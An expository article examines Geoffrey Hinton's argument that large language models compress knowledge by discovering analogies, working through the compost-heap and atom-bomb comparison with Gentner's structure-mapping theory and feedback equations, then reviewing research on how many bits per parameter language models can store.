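# Analogy-finding as compression in large language models

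## Hinton's claim and the argument behind it

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that large language models store knowledge by finding structure that different subjects share. A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text, mostly on documents from the web. Hinton's usual example is asking GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. By his account, GPT-4 answered that the two differ greatly in energy and timescale, but that a compost heap generates heat faster as it gets hotter, and an atom bomb produces neutrons faster as it produces more of them. Both are chain reactions. Hinton says most people cannot answer the question.

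In *Geoffrey Hinton*, an episode of the AI company Sana's podcast Strange Loop, Hinton tells the interviewer Joel Hellermark that, judging from this exchange, GPT-4 understood what the two have in common and used that understanding "to compress all that information into its weights". If so, he argues, it must be doing the same with hundreds of other analogies that people have not yet seen. He says creativity comes from seeing such analogies, and he expects larger models to be more creative than people.

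Sana's page is undated. In the conversation, Hinton refers to his last years at Google as past, and Fortune (2023) reported that he had announced his resignation on 1 May 2023. He also mentions a time before GPT-4 was multimodal (able to handle images as well as text). The conversation therefore took place after the spring of 2023, probably some months later. The transcript is automatic and comes with a warning about errors. It gives the name of the model Hinton questioned as "Gpt3 for", but the lines that follow and his later tellings make it clear that he said GPT-4.

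### Weights, prediction and representations

The weights of a neural network are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model retains from its training. Engineers also call them parameters, and Hinton usually calls them connections or connection strengths. A network consists of layers of simple units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit influences another. Hinton likes to explain this influence as voting. In an interview for the podcast The Diary of a CEO (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), he describes a small piece of learning as a change from 2.4 votes to 2.5 for switching another unit on.

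A language model learns its weights by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might follow. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase or decrease would have made the actual next token more probable, and training moves each weight a little in that direction. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answer. Hinton told the podcaster Yascha Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, that this is why language offers trillions of training examples.

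A representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a network uses at some layer to stand for a word, a thing or a situation. On Jon Stewart's The Weekly Show in October 2025 (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), Hinton described a representation as a set of active features. Tuesday and Wednesday activate nearly the same set. He said that concepts in a brain overlap in the same way, so cat and dog share the features for being animate, hairy and perhaps a pet.

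Overlap of this kind already saves space. Hinton contrasts it with the older way of predicting words, which used a large table of phrases. After "fish and", the program would find in the table that "chips" was common. The table needs a separate entry for each phrase, whereas a model can learn a feature such as "animate" once and use it for every animal. The compost heap example extends the idea from features shared by two things to a pattern of cause and effect shared by two processes.

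### How Hinton has put the claim since 2023

Hinton stated the parts of the argument separately before he put them together. On 2 May 2023, the day after his resignation became public, he told the BBC that GPT-4 "eclipses a person in the amount of general knowledge it has", as Fortune reported. He did not yet think such systems were more intelligent than people. Two days later, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether they would become more intelligent.

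Hinton compares chatbots with the brain in an undated exchange with the broadcaster Scott Pelley, reproduced on the website Digital Scholarship. He says the biggest chatbots have only about a trillion connections, while the human brain has about 100 trillion, and yet the chatbot knows far more. He takes this to suggest "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". This argument does not involve analogy, and a better learning procedure could in principle owe its advantage to something other than structure that different subjects share.

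Both numbers are rough. The November 2023 New Yorker profile of Hinton gives "a hundred trillion connections or more" for the brain. Hinton gives an order of magnitude for the models and adds that many have fewer than a trillion connections. He also spoke of hundreds of billions to Mounk.

Hinton explains analogy differently in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, an undated interview with Brooke Gladstone. He says that once a large network has learned large vectors, analogical reasoning turns out to be "particularly easy". He attributes this to the form of the representations and doesn't mention a shortage of connections in that answer.

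Hinton gave the fullest version of the argument in his Diary of a CEO interview of 16 June 2025. When the host, Steven Bartlett, could not say why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, Hinton told him GPT-4's answer and then explained his own reasoning. He argued that a model that has a trillion connections and has to know thousands of times more than a person must compress its knowledge, which requires it "to see analogies between different things". It would have to notice all the things that are chain reactions, encode the basic idea of a chain reaction, and then encode how the cases differ, which takes less room than encoding each case separately.

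Hinton bases his belief that GPT-4 had already found the analogy during training on the model's shortage of connections, not on the quality of its answer. A good answer would be equally consistent with GPT-4 having first made the comparison when he asked for it. He stresses that GPT-4 could not search the web at the time, which rules out a search, but the training text may still have contained the same comparison.

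Hinton told Mounk after the Nobel Prize that models squeeze "trillions of bits of knowledge into only a trillion connections". "Bits" may mean binary digits or simply pieces, and the result of the storage argument depends on which he meant. He said a brain has the opposite problem. A person lives for about two billion seconds and has a hundred trillion connections, or about 50,000 for every second of life. A model with a trillion connections and several trillion examples has less than one connection per example. Hinton thinks backpropagation suits the model's situation well, and he gives the contrast as one reason to suspect that brains learn in some other way.

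Hinton made the latest of these statements on the 28 February 2026 episode of StarTalk, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson doubted that an AI system would ever produce a new theory of the universe. Hinton replied that he thought one would, and gave the compost heap as his example. GPT-4, he said, "had to understand that to pack all that knowledge into so few connections". He called this "a source of much creativity", whereas he had told Bartlett that models would be much more creative than people. Earlier in the episode, he had been more reserved about great literature, saying that work that means a great deal to people may require experiences like theirs, including mortality, and that he did not think anyone knew the answer yet.

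### The argument in steps

Put together from these interviews, the argument runs as follows.

1. A large language model knows far more than any one person, by Hinton's estimate thousands of times more.
2. It has about a trillion connections at most, and a human brain has about a hundred trillion.
3. With so much to hold and so few connections, the model cannot record its knowledge one item at a time. It must use an efficient code.
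4. The efficient way to encode things that work alike is to record once what they have in common, and then to record how each one differs.
5. Things can work alike even when they belong to subjects as far apart as gardening and nuclear weapons.
6. A model that has compressed its knowledge has therefore encoded links between distant subjects, and some of these are links that people have never noticed.
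7. Much of creativity consists in seeing such links, so models will be creative, and in time more creative than people.

If both opening figures are right, a model holds hundreds of thousands of times as much knowledge per connection as a brain, since it has thousands of times the knowledge in a hundredth of the connections. But this ratio alone does not establish that the model is short of room. A brain might hold little per connection because it has no need to use its connections sparingly. Hinton's account suggests this, since he told Mounk that people have "connections to spare". Whether a model is short of room depends on how much a trillion weights can hold and how much knowledge there is to put into them.

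The argument then moves from what an efficient code would look like to what training produces. Backpropagation adjusts weights so that the model predicts better, which may or may not lead to the most compact code. It could find what closely related subjects have in common, such as two kinds of bomb, but miss what distant subjects have in common. In the interviews, Hinton uses the compost heap example as evidence that training finds the distant similarities too.

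In the Sana interview, Hellermark raised an objection to the last two steps. Hinton had cited AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, whose 37th move in a famous match looked like a mistake to experts and later proved brilliant. Hellermark pointed out that AlphaGo had gone beyond human play by playing against itself, whereas a language model learns from what people have written. Hinton granted that self-play "may well be a missing component" but did not think it entirely necessary. He described an old experiment with handwritten digits in which he made half of the training labels wrong, and the network still got its error rate down to 5% or less. This shows that a network can do better than the examples it learns from, but this one did so by recovering a pattern that was already in the data, which is different from connecting two subjects that nobody has connected.

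On StarTalk, Hinton came closer to Hellermark's position. He said that predicting the next word in human documents is very much like predicting an expert's next move in Go, and that a program that learns this way will never get much better than the experts. He expected further progress from models that reason over their own beliefs, look for inconsistencies and correct them. This seems to conflict with the compost heap example, in which predicting human text is supposed to be enough to produce analogies that no human has seen. The two statements are compatible if the new analogies connect knowledge that people have written down in separate places but never brought together. Hinton does not say this explicitly, but he told Bartlett that such systems "can draw new conclusions from much more data than a person ever saw".

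### Four claims

The argument contains four claims that can be true or false separately, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The storage claim is that models hold too much knowledge for their weights to store it item by item. To test it, researchers need to measure how much information a weight can hold and how much information a model's demonstrated knowledge contains, using the same unit for both. It counts for the claim if the knowledge, written out as separate items, would exceed the weights' capacity, and against it if the knowledge would easily fit, regardless of how poorly a brain compares. Hinton also told Tyson that chatbots do not store strings of words but make up something plausible when asked, as people do when they remember. A model that could recite large parts of its training text would be evidence against that description.

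According to the shared-structure claim, models save space by encoding different domains with the same internal structure, where a domain is a subject area taken as a set of things and the relations between them. Testing the claim requires evidence from inside the network, because a model might give good answers in conversation with or without a common code. The evidence would support the claim if the same components became active for a compost heap and for a bomb, if the overlap went beyond what the two subjects' common vocabulary explains, and if changing those components disturbed what the model does with both. Separate machinery for each subject, or an overlap that disappeared once the wording no longer matched, would be evidence against it.

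The transfer claim adds that, because of this sharing, what a model learns in one domain improves what it does in another. Hinton's account of the compost heap does not include this step, though readers can easily infer it. He comes near it on StarTalk when he says that a network that has found regularities in its data can apply them to new cases and recognise a unicorn without ever having seen one. He also describes there a model that was good at mathematics until further training taught it to give wrong answers, after which it gave wrong answers on other subjects as well. In that case, training in one area did change behaviour elsewhere, but it spread a habit of answering wrongly and made the model worse. The transfer claim would gain support if a model trained on one domain improved on a second with the same relational pattern, and improved less or not at all on a third that lacked the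 pattern but resembled the first just as closely in other respects. Equal gains on the second and third domains, or no gain on either, would count against it.

Hinton's boldest conclusion is the discovery claim, that models hold analogies people have not noticed and that this makes them creative. The claim would gain support if a model produced an analogy between two fields that specialists in both found correct and nobody could trace to an earlier text. If the analogy appeared in an old textbook, it would show recall. Evidence against the claim is harder to find, because a model might hold an analogy in its weights but never express it if nobody asks the right question. The closest thing to disproof would be a long, systematic search in which all the sound analogies had already appeared in print and specialists rejected the new ones.

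## What an analogy is, worked through on the compost heap and the atom bomb

The claims about shared structure, transfer and discovery all depend on what it means for two subjects to have the same structure. The psychologist Dedre Gentner gave an answer in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that researchers on analogy still build on. She defines an analogy as a claim that a pattern of relations normally found in one domain also applies in another. She calls the familiar domain the base and the domain to be explained the target.

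### Objects, attributes and relations

Gentner describes a domain as a set of objects with attributes and relations. An attribute, such as the yellowness of the sun, belongs to a single object. A relation connects two or more objects, as when a planet revolves around the sun. Relations can also connect other relations, and Gentner calls these higher-order relations. For example, the sun's attraction of the planet causes the planet to revolve around the sun.

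To interpret an analogy, a person pairs up the objects of the two domains, drops their attributes and carries over the relations between them. Gentner's main example is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system, which pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet. People conclude from it that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow like the sun.

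Even among relations, only some carry over. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but only "more massive" applies to the nucleus and the electron. Gentner explains this with the systematicity principle: people prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. Mass, distance, attraction and revolution constrain each other. If the attraction weakened, for instance, the distance would grow. Temperature is not part of that system, so people leave it out of the analogy.

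Connected systems also make analogies useful for reasoning. If a fact in the base belongs to the matched system but has no counterpart yet in the target, a person can carry it over as a guess, called a candidate inference. Gentner discusses the comparison of heat to water, which teachers use to explain why a warm house cools in winter. Someone who pairs heat with water and the house with a vessel, and who knows that water runs out of a punctured vessel, can infer that heat will escape through a gap in the wall. Gentner (2025) stresses in the encyclopedia article *Analogy* that such inferences can be wrong. People have to check that they fit the mapping, do not contradict known facts about the target and, if there is a goal, are relevant to it.

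The theory starts from a description that already divides each domain into objects and relations. Gentner intends this description to capture how people think of a situation. Researchers studying a language model start instead with vectors and weights, and must work out whether anything in them corresponds to a relation such as "speeds up".

### Other kinds of similarity

Surface similarity consists of shared attributes. A sunflower looks like the sun, but knowing about the sun does not help anyone understand how a sunflower grows. Gentner calls this a mere appearance match. When two domains share both attributes and relations, such as our solar system and another star with planets, she calls it literal similarity. She treats the difference between literal similarity and analogy as a matter of degree.

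Researchers distinguish between near and far analogies. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes near analogies as sharing both surface features and structure, and far analogies as sharing structure but very few surface features. A compost heap and a damp haystack that heats up form a near analogy, since both are piles of plant matter full of microbes. A compost heap and an atom bomb form a far analogy, the kind that language models have tended to handle badly.

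Two things can also belong to one category without being analogous. A compost heap and a wheelbarrow are both found in gardens, but no part of the heap plays the same role as a part of the wheelbarrow. Some categories, however, such as "chain reaction", are defined by a relational pattern. Gentner points out that when a teacher says the hydrogen atom is a central force system, the student applies an abstract pattern directly to the atom without needing to think about the sun.

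A schema is a pattern stated without the details of any particular domain. Gentner reports that comparing two cases makes their common structure easier to notice, and that people may then remember it as a schema, especially if it has a name. Hinton's account concerns schemas more than direct comparisons, since a model that stored the chain reaction as a schema could link the compost heap to the atom bomb without having compared them.

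Many tests of analogy use a much simpler form, A is to B as C is to D, as in 3 : 6 :: 2 : 4 or "horse is to donkey as wolf is to fox". Each requires only one relation. The compost example would become "heat is to a compost heap as neutrons are to an atom bomb". A person could complete that by knowing that heat builds up in heaps and neutrons build up in bombs, without knowing that either speeds up its own production. Success on four-term problems is therefore weak evidence that a person or model can match a connected system of relations.

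### Mapping the heap onto the bomb

In nuclear fission, a neutron splits a nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these can split further nuclei. Some neutrons escape from the material, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. Let N be the number of free neutrons, k the average number of successors that each neutron has in the next generation, and τ the time between generations. Then

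dN/dt = (k − 1)N/τ

Each neutron disappears and k others replace it, so the net gain is k − 1 per neutron per generation. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, continues at a steady rate if k is exactly 1, and grows exponentially if k is above 1. The value of k depends on the balance between neutrons gained and lost. *Reactor Kinetics and Control* (Kadak, 2008) gives the rate of change in a reactor as production minus absorption minus leakage.

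A compost heap has a balance of heat. Luangwilai, Sidhu and colleagues (2010), in *The Semenov formulation of the biological self-heating process in compost piles*, model a heap that has the same temperature throughout. If the oxygen supply is held constant to keep things simple, their equation has the form

cV dT/dt = Vq(T) − hS(T − Tₐ)

V is the volume of the heap, S its surface area, T its temperature and Tₐ the temperature of the surrounding air. The constant c is the heat needed to warm a unit of volume by one degree, and h measures how easily heat crosses the surface. The function q(T) is the heat that microbes produce in each unit of volume as they digest the material. It rises with temperature at first, because warmth speeds up the microbes' enzymes, and then falls as they die or become dormant. *A simple spatial model for self-heating compost piles* (Sidhu, Nelson and Chen, 2007)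 uses the same kind of function, which peaks at about 66°C with the paper's constants.

| Role in the pattern | Atom bomb | Compost heap |
|---|---|---|
| What builds up | Free neutrons | Heat |
| What produces it | Nuclei that split | Microbes that digest plant and food waste |
| How it speeds up its own production | Neutrons split nuclei, which release more neutrons | Warmth makes the microbes work faster, up to a point |
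| How it is lost | Leakage through the surface, and absorption | Loss through the surface, and in air and water vapour |
| What the process uses up | Nuclei that can split | Food for the microbes, and oxygen |
| What happens at high levels | The simple equation contains no brake | Microbes die or become dormant, and production falls |
| Timescale | About a ten-millionth of a second per generation, in Kadak's lecture | Days to months |

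The third row is the core of the analogy. It contains a higher-order relation because it connects the amount of something with the rate at which more of it appears. The two rows below it belong to the same system, since loss and exhaustion both limit the growth. The timescales differ enormously, but they belong to corresponding processes. Gentner calls such differences "alignable" and finds that they stand out once people have made a mapping. Hinton reports that GPT-4's answer mentioned two of them, energy and timescale.

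The table also shows why the question is difficult. The heap's heat has to be paired with the bomb's neutrons, because the bomb's heat does not cause further fissions. But the bomb does produce heat, so it is tempting to pair heat with heat. A mapping is harder to make when things that do not correspond look alike, which Gentner lists among the known effects in research on analogy.

People answering Hinton's question do not have to think of the comparison themselves. Gentner describes a study by Trench and Minervino (2015) in which participants who had seen popular films with analogous situations, such as *Jurassic Park*, had to persuade someone with an analogy. Seventy per cent of them used the film when the new situation resembled it on the surface, but only 30 per cent did when it did not. By Hinton's account, a model has to find the connection between compost and bombs during training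 without anyone naming the two together, which is closer to the case without surface resemblance, where most participants failed to use the film.

### Chain reaction or positive feedback

On the Sana podcast, Hinton calls both the compost heap and the atom bomb forms of chain reaction. This is literally true of the bomb, where each neutron comes from a particular fission, so in principle one could draw a family tree of all the neutrons. One could not draw such a tree for a compost heap, because each unit of heat warms the heap a little and speeds up all the microbes nearby, rather than setting off one particular act of digestion.

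Positive feedback describes this better. An increase in a quantity causes a further increase in the same quantity, by whatever route. *Composting Process Control Based on Interaction Between Microbial Heat Output and Temperature* (MacGregor, Miller and colleagues, 1981) describes such a loop, in which the microbes' activity affects the temperature, and the temperature influences their activity and therefore their heat output.

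Composters use the term "chain reaction" in another sense. Coker (2021), in *Spontaneous Combustion In Composting*, applies it to the sequence of stages by which a pile can catch fire. Living cells and microbes heat the pile first. At about 80°C, direct chemical oxidation takes over, and the breakdown of the material by heat releases more heat. Each stage heats the pile enough for the next to begin. There is also positive feedback within the stages, since by Coker's rule of thumb the reaction rate doubles with every 10°C rise. The article appeared in July 2021, so at least one text used the phrase about compost before GPT-4's release. The phrase alone is therefore not evidence that GPT-4 discovered the connection, though it may not have learned it from such a text.

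The choice of schema matters because the two equations behave differently. Doubling the number of neutrons doubles the number of successors, so whether the population grows depends on k, not on the starting number. In a compost heap, heat production does not rise in proportion to temperature, so whether the heap takes off can depend on how warm it already is. As the heap warms, it also eventually harms the microbes that heat it, whereas having more neutrons does not make them less able to split nuclei.

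Gentner requires the relations in an analogy to match exactly, but she allows similar relations to be restated as identical parts. "Neutrons cause neutrons" and "heat speeds up the microbes that make heat" are different relations, but both contain "more of this leads to faster production of this". Adding a loss that works against the growth gives the schema that fits both cases, so Hinton's analogy still holds at this more general level. However, a more general schema contains less detail, so a model that used it would have to store more about each case separately, which limits the space that sharing could save.

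### Testing a candidate inference

A piece of fissile material has a critical size, at which k reaches 1. Neutrons arise throughout the volume but leak out through the surface, so a larger piece of the same material and shape loses a smaller share of them and has a higher k.

The analogy suggests that a compost heap should have a critical size as well, since microbes produce heat throughout the volume and the heap loses it through the surface. For a cube with sides of length L, the volume is L³ and the surface is 6L², so each unit of volume has 6/L units of surface. Dividing the heat equation by the volume gives

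c dT/dt = q(T) − (6h/L)(T − Tₐ)

Doubling L halves the loss and leaves the production unchanged. In a small heap, production and loss balance at a temperature only slightly above air temperature. Beyond a certain size, this balance can disappear, and the heap then warms until q(T) falls enough for production and loss to balance again at a much higher temperature.

Practical composting advice agrees with this. Klickitat County's *Volume & Construction* gives a three-foot cube (about 90 cm per side) as the minimum that will hold heat. It adds that insulated piles can be much smaller, which the equation also implies, since insulation lowers h. *Overcoming Challenges Of Winter Composting* (King, Matassa and colleagues, 2012) cites tests at Woods End Laboratories on bins of 8 to 50 cubic feet, all filled with the same mixture. Bins below 20 cubic feet seemed too small to heat themselves properly.

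King and colleagues then filled four bins of about one cubic yard (27 cubic feet) each and left them outside through a Maine winter. Two bins with a good mixture of leaves and food scraps became hot within two weeks and stayed hot for the whole 18-week study, whatever the weather. A bin with only leaves cooled back to air temperature after two weeks, and one with too much food stayed wet and never got as hot as the mixed bins. Size alone was therefore not enough, which is consistent with the analogy because the critical size of fissile material also depends on what the material is.

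The mathematical literature uses the same term. In *Mathematical modelling of the self-heating process in compost piles*, Sidhu, Nelson and colleagues (2007) aimed to determine the "critical sizes of the compost piles". In the spatial model by Sidhu, Nelson and Chen, a one-dimensional pile stays close to air temperature until its length reaches 16.8 metres. Slightly longer piles jump to a hot state, and at 17.5 metres the maximum temperature settles at about 90°C.

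These lengths are far greater than the 90 centimetres that work in a garden. The model's pile loses heat only by conduction, so it should be easier to keep warm than a real one. The microbes in a good garden mixture therefore probably produce heat much faster than the model assumes. This means the model supports the existence of a threshold, but the bins better indicate where it is.

The compost models also differ from fission in ways that nobody could have predicted from the bomb. Once hot, the one-dimensional pile stays hot until it has shrunk to 9.5 metres. Between 9.5 and 16.8 metres it can be in either state, depending on its history, whereas the neutron equation has a single boundary, at k = 1. In the model by Luangwilai and colleagues, a heap has no critical size if oxygen enters slowly compared with the rate at which the microbes use it. Its temperature rises gradually with size,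 without a jump.

The largest mismatch is that a compost heap needs oxygen from outside, while a fission reaction needs nothing from outside to keep going. Oxygen enters the heap through the same surface that heat escapes from, so a larger heap keeps its heat better but has more trouble getting air to its centre. This is why Klickitat County also limits piles to five feet in height and width, and why the Woods End tests found less activity in the core of bins above 30 cubic feet. Lack of oxygen also holds back fires. In the model by Sidhu and colleagues, a pile that uses up its oxygen reaches the typical ignition temperature of 150°C only if it is more than 114 metres long. Without the oxygen limit, it ignites at about 31 metres.

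The role of the surface is harder to confirm. Luangwilai, Sidhu and Nelson (2022), in *Understanding the factors affecting the self-heating process of compost piles*, modelled piles with triangular, trapezoidal and rectangular cross-sections, all with the same volume and a base 20 metres wide. The temperatures were nearly identical, and they concluded that volume matters and shape does not. Shape should matter if heat escapes through the surface, but the comparison hardly tests this because the three shapes have almost equal surfaces. From the dimensions given, the exposed outline of each cross-section works out at between 35 and 40 metres.

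A stronger objection comes from large composting plants that blow air through the material. MacGregor and colleagues found that ventilation removes heat mainly by evaporating water. BioCycle (2005) reports a calculation that, at one such plant, air flow and evaporation had to carry away about three quarters of the heat. An operator can increase that loss by turning up the fans, whatever the surface area. The candidate inference therefore holds best for unventilated heaps, the kind most gardeners have.

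### Other cases, and a false friend

An epidemic fits the schema so well that its early growth follows the fission equation. N becomes the number of infectious people, k the average number each infects, and τ the time from one infection to the next. Each infection comes from an earlier one, so an epidemic is a chain reaction in the strict sense. It slows when too few people are left to infect.

A bank run works more like a compost heap. Withdrawals make other depositors worry that the bank will run out of money, and the worry leads to more withdrawals. Withdrawals act through a shared state, the depositors' confidence, much as heat acts through temperature, so no withdrawal has to cause any particular later one. A run can have a threshold beyond which it feeds itself, but the inference about critical size doesn't carry over. That inference depends on geometry as well as feedback, and a bank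 has nothing like the surface through which a heap loses heat.

Ordinary radioactive decay looks much more like an atom bomb than either of these, since it involves unstable nuclei, radiation and heat. But each nucleus decays at random, whether or not its neighbours have, and the heat does not speed up the decay, so the output falls steadily from the start. Someone who sorted subjects by the feedback schema would group the bomb with the compost heap and leave out radioactive decay. Sorting by vocabulary would instead put the bomb with radioactive decay and leave out the compost heap.

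## How much information the weights can hold

Researchers can test the storage claim in bits, because next-token prediction has an exact meaning in that unit.

### Prediction as compression

Anyone with a model that predicts text can use it to compress text without losing a character. The standard method, arithmetic coding, dates from the 1970s and turns a message into one number between 0 and 1. The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability under the model. It keeps the share of the token that occurs, divides that share among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end. A token with probability p shrinks the interval to p times its previous width. Picking out an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w bits, so each token adds −log₂ p bits to the compressed message. The recipient runs the same model, divides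 the interval the same way, and reads off the tokens one by one.

With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, one for each word, and no model, each word in the phrase "fish and chips" takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits to encode, so the phrase takes 33 bits. If a model gives "fish" a probability of 1/256, "and" a probability of 1/8 after "fish", and "chips" a probability of 1/2 after "fish and", the words take 8, 3 and 1 bits, and the phrase has a code length of 12 bits, apart from a little rounding. If the text had ended in "bicycles" instead, with a probability of 1/1,024, the last word alone would have taken 10 bits.

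Training a language model lowers this sum over the training text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes the usual training objective as maximizing compression.

### Compressing with a model and compressing into one

Delétang and colleagues tested how well existing models compress files. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, reduced the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 8.3% of their size, while the common program gzip reduced them to 32.3%. But decompressing the file also requires a copy of Chinchilla, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. With the weights included, the compressed version is about 140 times the size of the original.

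The 8.3% measures how few bits a text needs once the sender and receiver both have the model. Hinton's argument is about how much information training has put into the weights, and a good compression rate is only indirect evidence of that. Chinchilla was trained mostly on text, but it also compressed patches of greyscale photographs to less than half their size, which was better than the image format PNG. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to pick up patterns in its input as it reads. Some of the compression can therefore come from patterns in the file itself rather than from information stored in the weights.

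### Measuring capacity with random text

A model may give a passage of ordinary text a short code length because it has stored the passage or because it is good at predicting English. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) distinguish generalisation, which is what a model has learned about the process that produces the data, from unintended memorisation, which is what it retains about its particular training examples. For instance, a model that correctly gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have worked it out without having seen the answer.

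For a training passage x, they define

unintended memorisation = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

Here θ̂ is the trained model, θ is a reference model representing general knowledge of such data, and H is the code length of the passage x given whatever follows the bar. If the trained model makes the code shorter than the reference model does, it must hold information specific to that passage.

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training small GPT-2-type models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on random data that the models could memorise but not generalise from. Each sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits and did not help to predict any other sequence. The models memorised small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the total number of memorised bits levelled off. This limit was proportional to the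 number of weights, at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight.

Storing each of these models' weights in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the extra bits held little additional information. Morris and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because training may not find the best possible weights.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters. The model held 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. This supports the original figure and shows that stopping training early can make a model's capacity look considerably smaller than it is.

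Morris and colleagues then trained models on deduplicated web text. As the dataset grew, unintended memorisation rose until the models reached capacity, then declined. Predictions on unseen text worsened as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it. The paper suggests this may happen because a model that can no longer store passages individually has to share information between them.

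This is close to Hinton's reasoning, and the timing fits it. However, the experiment measured code lengths and did not examine what the models shared between passages, which could have been spelling and grammar. The models also kept storing some passages individually. In a model with 20 million weights, trained on far more English text than it could hold, the most strongly memorised passages included many in Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. Little else in the training data would have helped to predict such passages, so the model had little to share between them and other text.

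### Why the figures differ

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models store when trained on facts instead of random text. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities, for example, contains about 16 bits of information. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times during training stored about 2 bits per parameter, and models that saw it 100 times stored about 1. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

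Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, obtained almost the same figure with random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France". Counting every weight, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all but the smallest datasets. They searched widely for good training settings and showed each fact up to 40,000 times. Their main result, that the number of facts a network can learn grows exponentially with its width, seems to imply a much larger capacity because it leaves out the table of vectors that represent individual words, which accounts for 99% of the weights in their largest experiment.

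The lowest figure, about 0.8, comes from Song and Ye's *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026). They trained networks with roughly 5,000 to 20,000 weights to attach random labels to short sequences.

| Source | What the network memorised | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences of 64 tokens | 1 million steps | 3.5–3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences of 64 tokens | 256,000 steps | 3.95 |
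| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | Each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | Each fact seen up to 40,000 times | 2.04–2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Up to 5,000 passes through the data | 0.785 |

Part of the spread comes from the length of training. Morris and colleagues trained each model on about two billion sequences, counting repeats, so each sequence in a dataset of 100,000 appeared about 20,000 times. The scoring also differs, since Basareh and colleagues required a network to get every fact right, while Morris and colleagues counted partial savings on datasets too large to memorise.

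Song and Ye's networks also trained under conditions that hinder memorisation. Dropout switched off a random fifth of certain signals at each step, and strong weight decay pulled the weights towards zero. The networks had to learn only the label of each example, which carries less than 7 bits, not the whole sequence. These differences probably explain much of the gap, although no experiment has separated their effects.

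*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) sums up the evidence as showing that well-trained language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. All the direct measurements come from models far smaller than GPT-4, so applying them to a model with a trillion weights is an extrapolation.

### Grokking, and capacity against speed

Song and Ye wanted a capacity figure to study grokking, in which a network learns its training examples long before it can handle unseen examples of the same kind. Morris and colleagues use "grokking" more loosely, for the point at which a growing dataset fills a model's capacity and the model begins to generalise.

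Song and Ye trained networks to do division modulo a prime number. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The networks trained on half of all such problems for a given prime and were tested on the other half. Many networks with more than enough room to memorise the training half generalised at once, without a period of memorisation first, so having that much room does not always lead to grokking.

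Learning speed predicted the outcome better. Song and Ye measured how long each network took to solve unseen problems, and how long a network of the same size took to memorise an equal number of bits in random labels. Generalisation was faster in small networks, but memorisation sped up more steeply with size. Grokking began near the size at which memorisation became faster than generalisation. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes were almost perfectly correlated, though the predictions were about 48% too high.

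Memorisation took roughly 12e^(11.1f) passes through the data, where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. By this formula, data that would fill a tenth of the capacity take about 37 passes, and data that would fill half take about 3,100. Bigger networks therefore memorise the same data faster, as *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) also reports for language models.

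This weakens the "must" in Hinton's argument. A network can find a general rule while it still has plenty of room to store the answers, so a model that has found common structure was not necessarily short of space. In Hinton's favour, for several primes the smallest networks that solved the task had slightly less estimated capacity than a list of the training answers would have needed, so they must have found something more compact. However, most human knowledge lacks an exact rule like the one for division with remainders.

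### The numbers for a large model

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is about one bit for every 520 tokens of training text.

Their figure of around 7 terabytes for the training text appears to be a mistake. It would leave less than half a byte per token, when even a single letter normally takes one byte. English text averages about four bytes per token, which gives about 60 terabytes. The correction does not affect the figure of 0.002 bits, which depends only on the number of tokens.

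Much of those 60 terabytes is predictable, so the model's capacity should be compared with the text's compressed size. At the compression rate Chinchilla achieved on Wikipedia, the text would shrink to about 5 terabytes, roughly 1,400 times what the model can hold. A model with a trillion weights would hold 450 gigabytes, about an eleventh of the compressed text. These ratios are rough because web pages differ from Wikipedia and often repeat each other, but the smaller model cannot hold all of its training text.

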